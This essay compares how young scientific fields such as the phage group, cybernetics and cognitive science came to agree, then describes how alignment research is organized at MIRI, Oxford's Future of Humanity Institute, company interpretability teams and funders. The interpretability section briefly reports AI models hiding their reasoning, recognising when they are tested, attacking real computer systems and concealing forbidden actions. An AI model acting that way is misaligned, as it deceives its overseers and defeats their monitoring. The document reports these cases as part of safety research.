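| Cognitive science | Several foundations, then universities | Open to six disciplines | Several, none central | Computation; later, neural networks too | Journals, a society, more than 90 degree programs | Yes | Yes, with few departments | Yes, especially into psychology |
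| Complexity science | Federal agencies, then mostly private donors | Mostly visitors with jobs elsewhere | None for the whole field | Simulations; network models | Summer schools; few degrees | Yes | As institutes, not as a discipline | Yes, especially into network science |
| Phage group | Small foundation grants | Open to people who could do the mathematics | How genes copy themselves | Seven phages and one strain of bacteria | A yearly course and meetings | For decades | Yes, within molecular biology | Yes |

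### Shared problems and model systems

The phage group is the best evidence that a shared problem helps a field converge. Its members could check one another's numbers and settle an old dispute by experiment, whereas the Macy group never found a test that would settle whether the brain is digital.

Delbrück organized his work on the fungus *Phycomyces* in much the same way, but it was less successful, which counts against the idea that this is enough. Cognitive science also counts against it. Connectionists and symbolic theorists both studied how children learn the past tense, but the results did not force either side to give up its position.

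A shared problem therefore seems to help most when a result can change an opponent's mind. Organization can only partly bring this about, because founders can choose a narrow question and persuade others to work on it but cannot make it solvable.

### Formalisms

A common mathematical language was not enough to make cybernetics converge. Feedback theory and the logical neuron were both more exact than anything complexity scientists later agreed on. Control engineers, who could teach feedback through set problems, did converge on it. The anthropologists and psychiatrists at the Macy conferences had the vocabulary but no set problems to teach it with.

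A formalism helped the phage group more because it came with an experiment, so laboratories could compare the mutation rates they calculated. Cognitive science falls between these cases. Its computational language helped researchers design experiments but was general enough to describe rival theories of the same ability.

### Training, jobs and journals

The phage course supports the view that training holds a field together, and so does the contrasting case of von Foerster's laboratory, which had no teaching program for most of its existence. But cognitive science has dozens of degree programs and no agreed curriculum, and the Santa Fe Institute has lasted since 1984 without a discipline to train people for. Training and jobs evidently help a field persist, whether or not its members agree.

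A course's effect on convergence depends on what its teachers already agree about. The phage course could teach everyone the same methods because the group had already agreed on them. Joint programs in cognitive science probably passed on the divisions between disciplines along with the skills.

### Membership

Whether membership was strict or open does not distinguish well between the cases that converged and those that did not. The Macy group, whose regulars mostly invited people they knew, was small and selective, and it did not converge. The phage group began even smaller but welcomed anyone who could pass its mathematics test.

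Selecting for skill may therefore work better than selecting by acquaintance. The evidence is thin, though, because cognitive science partly converged without a test of skill. A group can also become more united by losing members with other interests, as the American Society for Cybernetics did after 1987.

### Funding

The amount of funding explains very little about which groups converged. The phage group converged with only a few small grants, while Soviet cyberneticians did not reach agreement despite generous state spending, nor did the participants in the Macy conferences despite seven years of steady support.

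The terms of the funding may matter more. Delbrück benefited from being free to choose his own problem. But the McDonnell–Pew program set a specific research aim for cognitive neuroscience, which became a more definite field than cognitive science, where Sloan had asked mainly for communication between disciplines. This comparison suggests that specific conditions help, but new brain scanners arrived at the same time and could also explain the difference.

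### Frickel and Gross's theory of scientific movements

Sociologists have looked for patterns in a wider range of cases. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research program against resistance from other scholars. They drew on failed movements as well as successful ones, and offered four propositions:

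- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their day.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as money, jobs and prestige.
- It is also more likely to succeed when it has places, such as laboratories, conferences and departments, where members can have sustained contact with possible recruits.
- Its success depends on whether members present its ideas in ways that appeal to people already in the field.

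The phage group fits the third proposition especially well, since its summer course gave it a place to recruit. But the Macy group also did well by these standards, with famous members, a patron, regular meetings and ideas in which almost any scholar could see their own subject. The group did not converge, although its ideas spread widely.

Frickel and Gross try to explain how movements gain followers, prestige and some institutional stability, but a movement can have all three while its members disagree. The process described in their fourth proposition may even hinder convergence. For example, the vague definition of complexity attracted people who did not need to agree on much.

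*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) criticizes the theory for listing favorable conditions without tracing how particular institutions and networks produced intellectual change. Frickel sees a related weakness in the evidence. He told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, that a case study describes one instance in rich detail but does not by itself produce general knowledge. In the interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), he called for explicit comparisons between disciplines, countries and periods.

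### How collaboration networks join up

In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) used publication records to follow eight fields from their beginnings, including string theory, quantum computing and prion research. For each field, they linked any two authors who had written a paper together. Then they measured the share of authors who belonged to the largest group in which chains of co-authors connected everyone.

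The fields began as scattered small groups. In all but one field, these groups merged until the largest contained most of the authors. The groups working on cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can take place at about room temperature, never merged, although the field had 871 publications and 1,637 authors according to *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), a project report on the same research.

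The researchers also found that collaboration becomes denser as a field grows, following the formula *links = A × authorsᵅ*, where *A* and *α* are constants for each field. If *α* is 1, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of links between co-authors, and the average author has as many co-authors as before. If *α* is 1.36, as it was for nanotechnology, doubling the authors multiplies the links by about 2.6, so the average author has 28 percent more co-authors. In most of the eight fields, this increase was between 9 and 30 percent. For cold fusion, *α* was about 1.

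*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) later compared nine fields, leaving out cold fusion. The network joined up at 61 authors in prion research, 915 in string theory and 6,285 in sustainability science, so the method is hard to use as an early test. When sustainability science had as many authors as cold fusion ever did, its network had not joined up either, although its rising density might have given an observer a clue.

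Bettencourt and Kaiser think a field joins up once researchers share questions, concepts and methods, so its coauthorship network may be a sign of convergence. But people also write papers together for other reasons, and some settled fields have little collaboration between groups. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the pattern on 50 topics in condensed matter physics, identified by computer from the wording of 189,000 articles. The authors formed a dense, dominant group in 22 topics, only a loose one in another 17, and hardly any in 9. Citron and Way warn that a field without a dense group may still be well established.

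Some of the failures came from incomplete data. Ten topics, mostly experimental, formed large connected groups when Citron and Way used a database with better coverage. The results also depended on how long they assumed a collaboration lasts. When they removed links between coauthors after two or five years without another joint paper, some large groups formed much more slowly or not at all.

Studies of other fields give more reason for caution. *Scale-free identity* (2024) divides research on social networks into five areas and finds that the largest connected group includes more than 20 percent of authors in only two, social psychology and complexity science. Complexity scientists collaborate in a better-connected network than economic sociologists do, even though they cannot agree on what complexity is.

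Different measures can also give different results for the same field. *A review on the use of complex networks in science education research* (2026) counts 204 authors, and the largest group of collaborators has only 30. But when it links authors by citations instead, 6,592 people form a single connected group. The researchers mostly work in separate teams while drawing on some of the same literature. Cognitive science, by contrast, has more collaboration across disciplines but no common core.

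### Does fragmentation slow progress?

Kuhn thought rival schools slow a science down. Fragmented fields do tend to progress less, but the lack of progress could keep them fragmented, or something else could cause both. Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015), in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, used a computer simulation to separate these possibilities.

They represented the possible answers to a research question as points on a plane, with the true answer at the center. Each of 100 simulated scientists starts at a random point and moves in a random direction. At every step, three forces change the scientist's path:

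- Evidence pulls the scientist toward the truth, more strongly from further away.
- The scientist's direction shifts toward the average direction of colleagues within a certain distance, whose views are similar enough to have an influence.
- Random errors change the scientist's direction and position.

The simulated scientists started inside a square with sides of length 1. They almost always reached a consensus close to the truth when colleagues up to 0.15 away could influence them. When only nearer colleagues could, they split into separate schools, and many stayed far from the truth.

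In a second experiment with their model, Balietti and colleagues set the initial number of schools. The more schools there were, the longer it took for three quarters of the scientists to get close to the truth, especially if they listened only to people with very similar views. Starting the scientists closer to the truth had almost no effect on how many schools remained later.

The model's assumptions may have ruled out the second effect, a success ending a dispute. Its scientists never know how close they are to the truth, and they cannot see that a distant school has a better answer. In Kuhn's example, by contrast, electricians abandoned their schools because they could see that Franklin had explained the Leyden jar.

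The pull of the truth is more useful for comparing young sciences. A stronger pull made the simulated field progress faster and left it less fragmented. About two thirds of its effect on progress came through the reduction in fragmentation, and the rest was direct. If real fields work this way, a field whose experiments give clear answers will tend to look both successful and united, however its founders organize it. When the pull was weak, simulated scientists who strongly influenced one another could all agree on a point far from the truth.

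Balietti and colleagues present these results as predictions and have not tested them on real disciplines. They also assume there is only one right answer and that evidence influences everyone equally, which may not be true in a field still arguing about what counts as evidence.

### Zollman's model of communication

A community can also reach the wrong answer because its members share their results too well. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* illustrates this with four medical researchers who can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. At the start, they estimate the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent respectively. Each uses the treatment that seems more promising, so only the last two try the new one.

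Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials have disappointing results. Each such result has a 40 percent chance if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse, so the chance of two in a row here is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds. If everyone hears about both trials, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment falls from 66 percent to 46 percent. All four researchers then use the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover their mistake.

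If the most optimistic researcher had known about only one of the trials, their estimate would have fallen to about 56 percent. They would have tried the new treatment again, and a better result could have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. Each researcher starts with a random belief, chooses the option that seems better, sees their own results and those of their neighbors, and updates their belief. The simulation ends when everyone has given up the new option or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that it is better. In one arrangement, the researchers form a ring, and each sees the results of two neighbors. In another, the "wheel", one member of the ring is also linked to everyone else. In the third, all the researchers are linked to one another.

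The ring was most likely to choose the better option, followed by the wheel and then the fully linked group. The fully linked group was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the ring. Zollman also tested every network of three to six researchers and found the same general trade-off between speed and reliability. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck misleads a few researchers while others continue to experiment. When only one of six researchers was still using the new option, the fully linked group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to abandon it in the next round.

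*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had made the two options very hard to tell apart, since the old one succeeded 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and disappeared by 52.5 percent. The advantage was larger when researchers ran fewer trials before updating their beliefs, because small samples are more often misleading.

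Large groups had less to gain from restricting communication. With Zollman's original success rates and 100 researchers, the fully linked group chose correctly 99.12 percent of the time and the ring 100 percent. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully linked group.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when the group is small, each sample is small and the options are hard to tell apart. Even then, they prefer remedies that keep alternatives under consideration without withholding evidence from anyone. A group can include some stubborn or exploratory members who continue to test the less popular option, or it can demand more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory.

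Young sciences often have few researchers and little data, so Zollman's warning may apply to them more than to mature ones. But his model assumes that everyone agrees on what the options are and how to test them. It fits the phage group better than the Macy group, which had few test results to share. The phage group's openness probably did little harm with the fluctuation test, because the answer was clear.

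In Zollman's model, scientists who give up the new treatment can lose access to the evidence about it, whereas scientists in the model by Balietti and colleagues are always drawn toward the truth. This difference helps explain why wider influence is harmful in the first model and helpful in the second. In a real field, convergence is therefore riskier if it stops people from doing the experiments that could prove them wrong.

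Newer models suggest a similar compromise. In *Better than best*, members of a group who always copy the best available solution can get stuck with a poor one. If they instead adopt any solution better than their own, the group keeps a variety of methods for longer and explores more before settling. Wu and O'Connor (2022) add in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the conditions that preserve diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

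### Selection and common causes

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five features. Even if each feature were only present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations. The cases are also not fully independent, since von Foerster belonged to both the Macy group and later American cybernetics, and the same foundations supported several people and places.

The groups compared here are also famous, which biases the comparison. Historians write about groups with celebrated members or important results. Many other small groups may have chosen one organism, taught a summer course and disappeared without a history. If so, the phage group's methods look more reliable than they were. The work on *Phycomyces* is a rare recorded example of such a case, and people remember it partly because Delbrück was already famous.

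Hindsight also affects the table. Knowing what became of the two groups makes it easy to say that the phage group had a shared problem and the Macy group did not, but in 1946 the Macy members could have said that they were all studying purposeful behavior. A fair test would need someone to classify young fields before their outcomes were known.

Tractable problems are probably the most important common cause of both institutions and convergence. An experiment that gives clear answers attracts money, students and agreement, so these will appear together even if none of them causes the others. Convergence may also have led to some of the institutions. The fluctuation test came before the phage treaty and course, and network scientists had well-known results before they founded their own society.

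Comparisons within one subject would be more convincing. For example, the universities that competed for McDonnell–Pew centers all had the same new scanners available, so comparing the winners with the losers could reveal more about the effect of the money than another comparison between cybernetics and molecular biology. Such a study would still have to account for the foundations having chosen the stronger applicants.

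### Ranking the features

Two features rank first among those that went with convergence: a shared problem that results can settle, and a model system that makes those results comparable. The one clear case of convergence had both, and the simulation by Balietti and colleagues gives a reason to expect this pattern. The main doubt is how much of the benefit founders can create by choosing the problem and model system well, and how much depends on the subject being ready.

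Training in common methods ranks second. It can spread an agreement quickly and maintain it, but it seems unable to create one. A formalism ranks third because cybernetics is such a strong counterexample. It ranks higher only if students can practice it on problems that everyone accepts as good examples.

Funding ranks fourth. Every group needed some, and money given for a specific research aim may help, but neither large sums nor long support reliably produced agreement. Membership rules rank last because strict and open groups both failed, and only one good case supports selection by skill.

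Funding would rank first if the features were ordered by their importance for survival rather than convergence. Von Foerster's laboratory closed after its grants ran out, while the Santa Fe Institute, which has willing donors, has kept going for decades without an agreed definition of its subject.

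## How alignment research is organized

Alignment researchers work in small nonprofits, in universities and inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The founders of these organizations disagreed about what was holding the research back. Some thought the field lacked basic concepts. Others thought that universities discouraged work on speculative questions, or that nobody could study the risks of advanced AI without an advanced AI to examine. Three examples show how differently they organized the work:

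| Feature | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013–2020 | Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024 | Company interpretability teams, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Private donors | A founding donor, academic grants, later large gifts | The companies |
| Membership | Mathematicians, later also engineers, with similar research tastes | Several disciplines, on short contracts | Employees |
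| Shared problem | What goals, agency and reasoning are | None; a changing list of neglected topics | Explaining and monitoring the behavior of current models |
| Formalism or model system | Logic, probability and decision theory | None | Tools for reading a model's internal activity, tried mostly on the companies' own models |
| Training, jobs and journals | A few jobs; little publication after 2018 | Two-year posts and doctoral scholarships | Jobs, fellowships and informal reports |

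### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent several years building a community of people interested in the subject. In 2013 it began to concentrate on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of goals, agency and rational choice.

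Nate Soares, who later ran the institute, called the purpose of this work "deconfusion". In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that a confused person cannot think about a topic for long without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a child who learns that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may try to subtract infinity from both sides and get 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were not much better off, but a student today can avoid the mistake by learning concepts Georg Cantor and others worked out later. Soares thought people were still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

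One of MIRI's best-known results, the theory of logical induction, deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi might sensibly give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. But the standard rules of probability assume that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so the probability has to be either 0 or 1. Logical induction describes how a reasoner could assign sensible odds to such statements and improve them over time. Soares considered it an achievement because nobody could have written down such a theory a few years earlier, though he did not expect engineers to use it.

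MIRI had a formalism and a set of shared problems but lacked results that could persuade a skeptic, and Soares admitted that its progress was visible mostly through abstract arguments. Membership depended on sharing the founders' taste. Soares warned engineers that if logical induction did not excite them, MIRI's newer work probably would not either.

MIRI's newer work, which began in 2017, relied more on software. The researchers wanted a method that people could understand and direct from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that trains today's neural networks. The shift toward software also let MIRI hire good engineers, whereas earlier only an unusual kind of mathematician had been able to speed up its research.

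### Research that MIRI kept to itself

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He mainly worried that a better understanding of AI might help people build more powerful systems before anyone could control them, and he considered this hard to predict.

Soares did not know whether MIRI's ideas would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. If a program needs the square root of a number between 1.9 and 2.1, ordinary arithmetic takes the middle value and gives 1.414. Interval arithmetic gives a range, from 1.378 to 1.450, that must contain the right answer. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its discoverer could safely tell everyone about it. Probability theory alone is not enough to sort pictures of cats, but it was central to developing the machine learning systems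 that can.

Soares also thought privacy would help his colleagues think. Some said they had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion secret. Writing for outsiders also took time. He compared MIRI's notes to the journals of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations, and most scientists lost little by waiting for the equations.

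Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get less outside criticism, and give donors less evidence that its work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy earlier, and it was able to do so in 2018 partly because money had become less scarce.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The research might have failed just as badly had it been done in public, but outsiders who never saw the technical details could not learn from the failure or judge whether any of the work was worth continuing. The phage group had the opposite rule, and its members could correct one another's mistakes. Faraday is also a doubtful precedent for secrecy, because Maxwell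 worked from results that Faraday had published.

### MIRI's turn to policy

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Bourgon had noticed that the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer opened the discussion by asking everyone how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

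One dissenter argued, in a note published with the announcement, that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. They wanted more experimental staff and more technical work to support safety standards, and expected technical arguments to be more persuasive to government scientists and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

The institute followed Bourgon's plan. By the end of 2025 it had about seven people working on communication, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller. A second team drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. The institute still supported "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). In 2026 it started a channel for news and analysis about AI.

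MIRI's finances held up much better than its research program. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021, just as the 2017 program was failing, meant it did not need another fundraiser until December 2025, which raised $3.4 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two further gifts, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together they roughly tripled the institute's reserves. Long and flexible support gave MIRI's theorists the freedom that Lakatos thought a young program needs, but they still did not find a method that worked.

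### Smaller theory groups

Other researchers have continued to work on agent foundations. Dovetail, a small group, considers the field pre-paradigmatic but thinks researchers in it broadly agree on which phenomena and problems they want to understand. Many of Dovetail's projects are attempts to find good definitions. This agreement about problems is weaker than the phage group's, because researchers can agree on what the problems are and still disagree about what would solve them.

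A group called Simplex has borrowed computational mechanics from complexity science. James Crutchfield, the physicist who had complained of having to choose between theory and experiment, helped develop this theory of how much of a system's past an observer must remember to predict its future as well as possible. An observer of the sequence 010101 needs to remember only the last digit, while an observer of fair coin tosses needs to remember nothing, because past tosses don't help predict the next one.

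Simplex's founders and their colleagues applied this to neural networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence. They generated sequences from a source they understood completely, worked out what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, and found the corresponding geometric pattern inside a small trained network. This is one of the few experiments in agent foundations to test a theoretical prediction that other laboratories can check. However, the source was very simple, and the result does not show how to give an AI good goals.

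### The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, explains that the institute gathered people from several disciplines and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. Academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a clear target and an established discipline, and FHI's topics had none of these. James Martin, whose donation paid for a new school of interdisciplinary institutes at Oxford, supplied the initial funding, which was meant to last three years.

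At first, the Future of Humanity Institute gave its researchers little protection from the demands of funders. It had only three salaried researchers besides Nick Bostrom, and they took a European grant to study the ethics of human enhancement while trying to make room for the questions that interested them more. They published forty journal papers in less than two years, some mainly to satisfy the terms of a grant.

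AI became a central subject at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about the ways humanity might destroy itself, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse because its members looked for a neglected topic, showed that research on it was possible, attracted other people to it and then moved on.

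Dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, so the institute gave most new researchers contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 percent of them. The short contracts let it take chances on unusual people. In 2018 it started two-year posts for young researchers, because applicants for its regular jobs often seemed too narrow. It also funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. The institute held very few planning meetings. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff.

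FHI's position within the Faculty of Philosophy made it hard to grow. The institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails, even after the donor and the university had both approved it, and one administrator named that amount of work "the Oxford". In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. Many of its researchers left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Oxford closed FHI on April 16, 2024.

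Sandberg worked at the institute for most of its existence and says his account is not unbiased. In its statement, Oxford called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers, but did not explain the dispute. Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He thinks FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept its informal habits after it had grown too large for them.

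Von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois closed after it lost its grants, whereas FHI had willing donors but its host stopped letting it use their money. In both cases the department had little reason of its own to keep the group going. Short contracts made FHI easier to close, since the Oxford faculty could just let them expire.

FHI did much better when judged by its ideas. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits it with launching entire fields, and FHI's own closing statement lists AI alignment and AI governance among the ideas it helped to start. But its members had no shared method. They chose topics by their importance to humanity, and a philosopher estimating the risk of extinction could not easily check the work of a colleague studying pandemics. In this respect FHI resembled the Macy group, although it also gave people jobs and training.

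### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams

Several large AI companies now employ alignment researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long argued that researchers need access to the most advanced systems because some safety problems may appear only in them. A company can also use what its researchers learn. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that studies the risks of AI models, trains Claude to be helpful and honest, designs its character and tests its behavior.

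Interpretability, the study of how trained AI models work internally, is an example of how this setting can change a research program. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes the Anthropic team's original goal as a full understanding of how neural networks work. The researchers would break a network into parts that people could understand, then show how the parts produce its behavior. In the year before the update, the team had moved toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

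Lindsey's first reason is that people are losing an easier way to supervise AI. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check it for signs of trouble. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may reply "Austin" without mentioning Texas, though a tool that reads its internal activity might still detect the idea of Texas. That omission is harmless, but a model could also leave out that it suspects a test or plans to break a rule.

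Anthropic also needs to explain past incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers are best equipped to find out.

The original goal had also proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language was going well. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activity this way. The company already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

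Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and that it is well placed to solve, and it measures progress by experiment.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of research at Anthropic on models that detect when they are being tested. Such a model may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the test useless. The researchers found they could address this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. Steering worked better than more complicated methods. Nanda concluded that researchers should start with a measurable task that stands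 in for a real safety goal, then use whichever method does best on it.

This gives interpretability researchers a way to settle arguments with results, which agent foundations mostly lacks. Two researchers with different theories of how networks represent ideas can still compare how often their tools detect that a model is hiding something. However, a tool may do well on the chosen task for reasons that do not carry over to more capable models. Predicting when it will fail would require the deeper understanding that both teams have moved away from pursuing, at least for now.

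The short horizon also worries some people outside the companies. One reader of Nanda and colleagues complained that a generation of safety researchers had acquired a "very marginalist mindset", aiming for small improvements without even trying to solve the whole problem. The reader later clarified that the complaint was mainly about other parts of the field. Lindsey's team is continuing some basic research on how models think and how training shapes their behavior. And if very powerful AI is only a few years away, a twenty-year program would finish too late to help.

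But both companies responded to the same pressures in the same way, so neither is likely to pick up a long-term idea that the other has dropped. This matters because the field is small. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish a lot, often informally. They introduce Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, by asking readers to treat it as they would a colleague speaking for a few minutes at a lab meeting. The paper describes an improvement to the "Jacobian lens", a tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing.

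The researchers built the original lens by calculating, at many places in many texts, how small changes in a model's internal activity would affect its later processing, then averaging the results. Very noisy results from some places distorted the average. The new version sorts the activity into groups, makes a separate calculation for each and learns how much weight to give them, which mostly means discarding the groups that give poor readings. Kola Ayonrinde led the project in Anthropic's fellowship program and released the code and a demonstration on Qwen, a model anyone can download.

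Open models such as Qwen could give interpretability researchers shared experimental subjects, as the seven phages did for geneticists, because any laboratory can repeat an experiment on them. Outsiders cannot repeat experiments on Claude's internal activity unless Anthropic gives them access, so they have to take some of the most important results on trust, including those about the models that people use. They can at least examine Anthropic's reports of its own failures, such as its October 2026 account of unintended actions by Claude.

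Companies also have commercial reasons to keep alignment methods private, because a model that is easier to direct can be a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from alignment research and then helped make chatbots popular. Soares therefore had reason to fear that alignment work might speed up AI, whether or not his remedy was right.

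Independent interpretability companies might share more research, but large companies can acquire them. In 2026 OpenAI discussed buying or working with the startup Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

### Antitrust law and cooperation between companies

Rival companies cooperate on some safety research. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published what they found. They also learn from each other's reports. For example, to support his concern about unwritten reasoning, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model.

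AI companies can share safety tests much more easily than they can agree to slow down. US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as a promise to limit what they sell. Customers lose nothing when two companies share a test for deception, but an agreement to delay the next models until the test improves would make customers wait for a better product, even if the companies' motives are good.

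On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

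Amodei and Altman may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. American law has treated joint research fairly leniently since the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which requires courts to weigh a joint project's effects instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Companies can therefore do a lot of alignment research together without a waiver. Agreeing on when to train or release a model is legally riskier, but it is the kind of cooperation that might give slower research time to catch up.

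Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Company lawyers could use guidance to judge which talks are legally safe. An exemption would give companies more protection, but they could use it to hide ordinary collusion, and the public would have trouble telling this from legitimate cooperation.

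Even with complete legal protection, the companies would compete for customers and staff. The law probably does more to prevent joint decisions about the pace of development than to prevent the exchange of research.

### Coefficient Giving and other funders

Outside the companies, the largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

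The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares it with other sources. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates, some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and "AI safety" includes much that is not alignment research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
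| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 percent of the 2025 total and is expected to supply a little under 60 percent in 2026. The sources are not fully independent. Moskovitz also gave money directly to MIRI and Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped create Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and also supports Lightcone Commons. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

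Coefficient Giving wants to spend quickly because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so it expects a dollar now to do more good than a dollar in two years. It also expects other donors to enter the field and wants organizations to be ready to use their money. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna already gave more than $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025, across all the causes it supports, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

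To move faster, the funder now requires active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator for a typical grant. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal, first spoke with the funder 12 days before receiving $10 million toward an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. Redwood is known for its work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are not aligned.

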